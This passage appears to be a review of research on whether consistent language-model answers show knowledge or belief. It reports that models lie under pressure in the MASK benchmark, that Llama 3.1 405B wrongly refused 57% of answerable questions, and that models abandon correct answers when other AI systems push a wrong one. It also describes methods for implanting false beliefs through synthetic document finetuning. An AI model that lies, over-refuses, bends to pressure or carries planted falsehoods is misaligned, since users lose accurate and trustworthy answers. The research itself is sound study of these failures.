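Suppose a model gives stable answers to 100 questions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. A second model gives the same answer for 90% of the right ones and 9.6% of the wrong ones. The two models then share 72 right answers and about two wrong ones, so a shared answer is right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the first model alone. However, keeping only the shared answers discards eight right ones. If the second model repeated 60% of the errors instead, the two would share 12 wrong answers, and a shared answer would be right only 86% of the time.

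Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, rather than comparing the two models' answers directly. They trained a probe on the second model's internal activity and combined its result with that of the first model's probe. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the first model, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC for detecting stable errors on SciQ from 0.83 to 0.88. Adding a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.85.

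Other methods don't need a trained probe. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the meaning of answers from a small group of models of similar size. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) passes one model's answer to a second model and measures the probability the second model assigns to its words. For example, if the first model confidently gives the year 1942 and the second assigns that year a low probability, the method flags a likely error. Both papers report that disagreement between models can reveal confident errors that signals from a single model miss.

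The main difficulty is that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

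The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result differs from Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's stable errors, including questions that the second model got right. If Llama 3.1 70B got a fifth of those questions wrong and repeated Qwen's mistake on half of that fifth, the overlap would be 10%. Open questions also allow more different wrong answers than four options do, and Tan and colleagues required both models to repeat the mistake consistently.

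Using models from different companies helps only a little. After allowing for other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 9.6% figure comes from models released in 2024 and may be too optimistic for today's stronger ones.

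Evidence from newer models supports this concern. Ding compared the GPT-4.1 family with three Claude models and found that confident errors recurred across the two companies' models. For the two smaller Claude models, the wrong answers matched more often than expected by chance. *The Future of Facts* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 to verify factual statements and found that both were wrong about the same statements more often than expected by chance. Some of this overlap could arise without the models having learned the same false fact, because certain statements are hard for any model.

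In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weaker models in the vote could also have lowered the result. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since 15 models have many chances to guess correctly.

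A small panel of different models can do much better. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six were genuine shared errors. In one, all the models gave energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Agreement among four models is strong evidence in this test, but it can't reveal a mistaken convention that they all share.

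### Whether a stable error shows a belief

A person who gives the same wrong answer in every conversation usually believes it. Someone who defends agreement as evidence could therefore argue that it is a sign of belief, and that stable errors are consistent with this because beliefs can be false.

Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that agreement alone shows knowledge, but the reply fits the dispositional account of belief. For example, a model that named Rosa Parks under every wording of the question, and also drew conclusions from her having been the first, would be behaving much like a person with a false belief about history.

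Other stable errors are harder to describe as false beliefs. One TruthfulQA question is why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose the answer that the mouse will probably ask for a glass of milk, as happens in a well-known picture book. The model was probably continuing the story, so its answer is poor evidence that it believes mice can talk. A stable preference for option D does not express a belief about medicine either.

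The models in Simhi and colleagues' study gave the right answer six times to the plain question and then a confident wrong one after a child's request for help. It may be better to say that such a model has mixed dispositions, like Schwitzgebel's driver heading for the closed bridge. If confidence in an answer were enough for belief, the model would instead hold two conflicting beliefs and express one or the other depending on the setting.

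A model may hold its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones, even when both are fully consistent. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), researchers repeated medical questions on which all the initial answers had agreed, this time adding retrieved evidence against the answer. The majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of cases when the original was wrong, but in only 3.3–5.5% when it was right. Irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the content of the evidence mattered. The model evidently held some of the wrong answers less firmly than their perfect agreement suggested, but roughly three quarters or more did not change.

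## Experiments that teach facts or press on stable answers

When an ordinary language model gives five matching answers, a tester usually can't trace their source, because few people outside the company that built the model know what text it was trained on. Controlled experiments address this in two ways. Some researchers write the facts themselves and train a model on them, so they know what it could have learned and in which words. Others take an answer that a model has given many times without variation, change one condition, and check whether the answer changes.

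### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program picked nearly all of these details at random and wrote them into a six-sentence biography, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. The researchers trained small models with GPT-2's design from scratch, using only the biographies. They then taught the models the question format by training them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

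Random details rule out most kinds of guessing. A model can guess the actor Jean Marais's native language from his name, but the name Anya Briar Forger gives no clue to an employer chosen at random. Always giving the same answer would help mainly with the place of work, because many of the employers were in New York.

| Training text for each person | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
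| Five biographies in different words, details in the same order | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly, yet they answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model over five times as large, trained for longer, also failed. Rewording and reordering both contributed to the 96.6%, but rewording alone helped less than shuffling the same six sentences.

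To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and used a probe to predict each detail from the internal activity at different points in the text. When a model had trained on one biography per person, the probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had stored the employer as the continuation of everything before it, including the birth date and university, so a question containing only the person's name wasn't enough for the model to recall the employer. When a model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

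A model can therefore store a fact word for word and still fail every question about it. Calderon and colleagues found that facts that were encoded but hard to recall were more common among obscure subjects. This may be because fewer people write about those subjects, so a model's training data probably contains the facts in fewer wordings.

The experiment varied the wording of the training text but asked each question in only one way, so it did not measure agreement. Training can also make facts available without varied wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Rewording the biographies of only some people also improved the answers about everyone else, which suggests that the models partly learned a general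 way of storing facts under names.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the design, partly because no detail can be inferred from another, so a model can't reach a right answer by reasoning.

### Implanted false facts

The models in the biography experiment had not already learned conflicting facts. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which in most cases had already learned the true ones. For each false fact, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, with background, reasons and consequences. A language model used this description to generate varied papers, news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, a method they call *synthetic document finetuning*.

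They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in four classes:

- *After the cutoff:* events later than the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- *Before the cutoff:* false but believable recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- *Subtle:* technical claims that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
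- *Egregious:* claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The tests went beyond rewording. To test *generality*, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven, give bakery kitchen safety advice, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. To test *robustness*, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. To examine *internal representation*, they used probes to compare implanted facts with true ones.

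Models trained on documents passed most of these tests for all but the egregious false facts. A persuasive prompt made the model use a false fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Direct edits to the parts of the model that store a fact did poorly throughout. In a test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. In one case, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

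Some beliefs showed up in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On a dispositional account, this is an in-between case of belief. A tester who only reworded the physics problem would have missed the inconsistency.

Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but failed to detect all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Detecting an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have relied on traces of the wording in the synthetic documents, which contained more words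 expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

These results make it hard to treat stable belief as knowledge, even when the belief passes tests much more demanding than rewording. The model's belief about the usual baking temperature changed because its training documents changed, although the usual temperature itself did not. In Nozick's terms, a model's belief is sensitive to a fact only to the extent that its training text is.

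A defender can answer that people are in the same position. Someone who read thousands of forged cookbooks would also end up believing the 450°F figure, and nobody concludes from this that readers of accurate cookbooks know nothing. That seems right, but it makes the defense depend on the quality of the answer's source rather than the answer's stability, and a tester can't judge the source from the answers.

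Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. Their score counted a response only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source. For facts that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-8B scored 9% before training, 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. When challenged, it still held the facts less firmly than models trained separately on each fact.

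They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the score further. They warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. They separately checked the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong", and found little sign that the trained model treated the supplied facts as untrue.

The same warning applies to agreement, which researchers can also train for directly, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT.

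### Four grades of known facts

Before *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on facts it doesn't know, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts the model already knew, they first asked PaLM 2-S, a middle-sized Google model from 2023, each question with ten different sets of four solved examples of the same kind. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

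The last column below shows how often the model answered each grade of test question correctly after ordinary further training, stopped when the model performed best.

| Grade | Rule | Share of questions | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer is right with all ten sets | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer is right with some sets | 23% | 67.6% |
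| Weakly known | Most likely answer is never right, but a resampled one is | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% | 1.8% |

The grades measure whether the model still gives the right answer when the examples and the random draw change. The wording of the question never changed, so the model could still get a highly known fact wrong when the question is reworded. The last column shows that at least the highest and lowest grades have some predictive value.

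The weakly known grade is the most doubtful, because a fact qualifies with one correct answer among 160 resampled ones. When asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model gave the right answer, journalist, but also film director, actor and musician. If the model answered "journalist" 2% of the time for any person it had no information about, 160 independent samples would include that answer at least once in 96% of cases. The low accuracy after training is as consistent with lucky guesses as with weakly stored facts.

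Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping the training when accuracy on separate questions peaked kept most of the harm away, since the model had by then learned few of the unknown facts. Continuing until it had memorised everything lowered its accuracy on other questions. They summed up the pattern in a formula, in percentage points:

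accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Each term in brackets is a share of the whole training set. By this formula, accuracy falls by about four points when the model learns unknown facts that make up half of the set. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

The damage extended to facts the model had seemed to know well. After it had memorised a training set made up only of unknown facts, it answered 55.8% of the highly known questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. None of those questions were in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned to give answers that weren't grounded in its stored knowledge. They tested only one model, but the drop shows that an answer can be stable in every test and still become wrong after unrelated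 training.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues used grades like these to change a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. The change also stopped longer training from lowering the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

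Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 took a related step by keeping the model's fine-tuning examples consistent with what it had learned in its main training. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a more direct approach, *R-tuning*, in which developers find the questions a model gets wrong, then train it to answer them with an expression such as "I don't know".

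*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) documents a longer procedure from a competition. The team labelled as unanswerable the questions that its system found hard to get right, and trained the model to decline them. Next it trained on pairs of responses, in which "I don't know" beat a wrong answer and lost to a right one. The last stage was a reward of *k* for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering beats declining when

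*p* × *k* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the model does better by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With *k* = 3, the threshold is 25%. Two models with the same stored facts could therefore decline very different numbers of questions if their values of *k* differ.

A more recent method does use rewording. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a training set into single claims. GPT-5-mini wrote five different questions for each claim, and the model they were going to train answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. This rule is lenient, since two supporting answers out of ten can be enough. GPT-5-mini then removed the unknown claims from the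 training answers, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained.

They trained Qwen 3 4B this way and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table compares it with the same model trained on the original answers.

| Training answers | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

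The new model fabricated facts less often but also gave users half as much information. Nearly all of its refusals were on subjects about which the ordinary version had given false information, although in a second test it also refused to answer about some well-known subjects. Becker and colleagues also point out that a model may have stored falsehoods, which training it on its own answers could reinforce.

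Training a model to decline questions also works less well for some kinds of error than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors based on associations the model has learned about a subject from errors with no such basis. After training to refuse on errors with no such basis, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where it had a misleading association. Training on association-based errors raised the 28% to only 33%. Many stable errors probably come from such associations, and a developer who relies on abstention would miss them.

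Whether a model declines to answer also depends on its instructions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to questions the model could not answer. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model no longer declined any of the unanswerable questions. A model can also decline too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from the HalluLens benchmark in which Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had the lowest rate of false answers on one task but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

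### Right in all 30 samples, then wrong

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 resampled attempts. Before each question, they then added a conversation in which several other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the other systems named Jacob Palis.

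Xu and colleagues conclude that repeated answers to one question reveal little about how firmly a model holds a belief. They propose to ask about related facts as well, and combine the results in a *neighbour-consistency* score:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of right answers to the original question, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for *m* related questions. The part in brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean, which a single bad result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A model that is always right on the original question and seven related ones, but right only one time in ten on an eighth, scores 0.75, or 0 if it is never right on the eighth.

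In one published case, researchers asked a model where in Waldo County, Maine, a railway began. The model correctly answered Belfast every time, but when they asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After they gave it a misleading text stating that Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

The researchers prepared about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and had people check them. They kept the facts that each model had always answered correctly, then compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table shows accuracy after one interfering message, either from another AI system or from a source such as a blog or a journal.

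| Model | Low scorers, AI message | High scorers, AI message | Low scorers, source | High scorers, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

High scorers held up better in every case, by 8 to 12 points. The gap was similar in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Still, the low scorers were right at least 70% of the time, so a low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact.

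The table also suggests that the 33.8% is better read as the result of one set-up than as the usual effect of wrong answers from other AI systems. In a later test of the same Qwen3 model, with all the other systems again giving the wrong answer, accuracy was about 62% on low-scoring questions and 81% on high-scoring ones. No mix of these two groups could average 33.8%, so the prompts or the questions must have differed between the tests in some way that matters a great deal.

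Xu and colleagues justify the score with an argument from Bayes' rule. A model with a well-connected belief should get nearly all the related questions right, while a model that has only memorised one fact should do no better than chance on them. The argument assumes that the memorising model's answers to related questions are independent, but a tendency to give the same answer by default can make them correlated. Most of the related questions are yes-or-no questions, and many ask about something that is true of the right answer, so a model that tends to say yes would do well without knowing the subject.

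The score is also stricter than coherence, which some philosophers require of belief. It counts right answers, so a set of false beliefs that fit together perfectly would score badly. A tester needs the correct answers to calculate the score, which comes close to measuring how much the model knows about the subject.

Familiarity could explain part of the difference. Another language model rated the typical high-scoring item 7 out of 10 for popularity and the typical low-scoring item 4, and the low-scoring items were also harder. A famous fact appears in more texts, which could make both its answer more robust and the related questions easier.

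### Whether giving way shows ignorance

Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might reasonably change their mind if six well-informed colleagues all said Sydney. That wouldn't show that they never knew it. A language model has an extra reason to defer, because the text in its prompt may be newer than its training data. According to this objection, the fall to 33.8% shows how much weight the model gives to other speakers, but little about what it has stored.

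Some of Xu and colleagues' results support the objection. When they asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answer, accuracy on the low-scoring facts rose from 70.8% to 83.5% in the test with an AI message. The model had evidently not lost those facts when it switched to wrong answers. Accuracy also rose markedly when just one of the other AI systems gave the correct answer, as one would expect if the model were weighing the opinions it had seen.

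The objection is weaker for another version of the test, in which the added text said nothing false. In one case, the model had correctly named Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii. When the only added text was a remark that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Queen Victoria instead. Like the neutral sentences that Wu and colleagues added, the remark was a distraction that gave no reason to change the answer, so the change suggests that the model knew the fact only weakly.

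Keeping an answer under pressure doesn't prove that a model knows it either. For most classes of fact, Slocum and colleagues' models kept their implanted false beliefs through four turns of counterargument. A model that knows a fact, unlike one that is merely stubborn, responds differently to good and bad evidence, so a test needs both kinds to detect the difference. *Unanimously Wrong* came closer to such a test when it found that contrary evidence overturned unanimous wrong answers several times as often as unanimous right ones.

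Training can change how firmly a model holds an answer without changing whether it can give that answer. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen 2.5 32B mostly got wrong and taught it those facts in different ways. Training on 10,000 reworded questions and answers raised accuracy to 92.4% on plain questions, but only to 30.9% under misleading context. Their own method, which trained the model to keep its answer when related or irrelevant text came first, reached 93.0% and 60.6%. The comparison favours their method because it used three times as many examples and trained the model on something close to the test. They acknowledge that the same training could help a model resist corrections to false information.

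Training on varied wordings let Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions about the invented biographies, and it let Qwen answer questions about the facts it was taught, but it gave Qwen little protection against contrary text.

### Beliefs and lies in the MASK benchmark

A model may also change its answer because a prompt gives it a reason to say something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models for this. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a statement known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to misstate whether it is true. Such a prompt might ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood.

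To detect a lie, the researchers also need to know what the model believes. They ask about the statement three times in a neutral way, with no pressure. If the statement can only be true or false, they add two indirect questions about related details. A language model then classifies each response by which version of the statement it supports. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, or the tested model says it doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief".

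The definitions compare three quantities: the model's belief *B*, the statement *S* it makes under pressure, and the truth *T*. The model lies if *S* differs from *B*, and its belief is inaccurate if *B* differs from *T*. The table applies these rules to an invented example about the capital of Australia.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Always Canberra | Canberra | Honest, accurate belief |
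| Always Canberra | Sydney | Lie, accurate belief |
| Always Sydney | Sydney | Honest, inaccurate belief |
| Always Sydney | Canberra | Lie, inaccurate belief |
| Some Canberra, some Sydney | Sydney | No belief, so no lie |

A model that always answers "Sydney" is wrong but not lying, because it is reporting what it believes, and a lie is ordinarily defined as a statement the speaker believes is false. Slocum and colleagues' cake-baking model would count as honest for the same reason. The fourth row is odder, since the model tells the truth and still counts as lying. Ren and colleagues build the intention to mislead into the situations rather than checking for it in each response.

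They also leave out pressure prompts that claim new evidence for the false version, because these might change the model's belief. The same objection applies to the misleading-context test. If a prompt gives the model a reason to think the facts are different, a changed answer doesn't show that the model is contradicting itself.

GPT-4o (2024) lied in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) in 26.6%. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the neutral answers reflected a real belief and that many of the changed answers did not come from ignorance.

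Even so, MASK uses agreement as its sign of belief, and a model can pass by giving a default answer without knowing the fact. Five independent guesses at a true-or-false statement would all match one time in 16, and a model that tends to say yes would pass far more often. If pressure then pushed such a model to the other answer, the benchmark would record a lie about something the model had never learned. The neutral questions may also include repeats of a single prompt, in which case they test agreement across repeated samples as much as across rewordings.

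The "no belief" verdict affects comparisons between models, because a model without stable answers has fewer chances to contradict them. Smaller models failed the consistency check more often. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of the examples, fewer than any of the larger models, but its beliefs were accurate in just 23.0%. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples in which a model had no belief, models trained with more computing power still tended to score lower on honesty, although the relationship was weaker.
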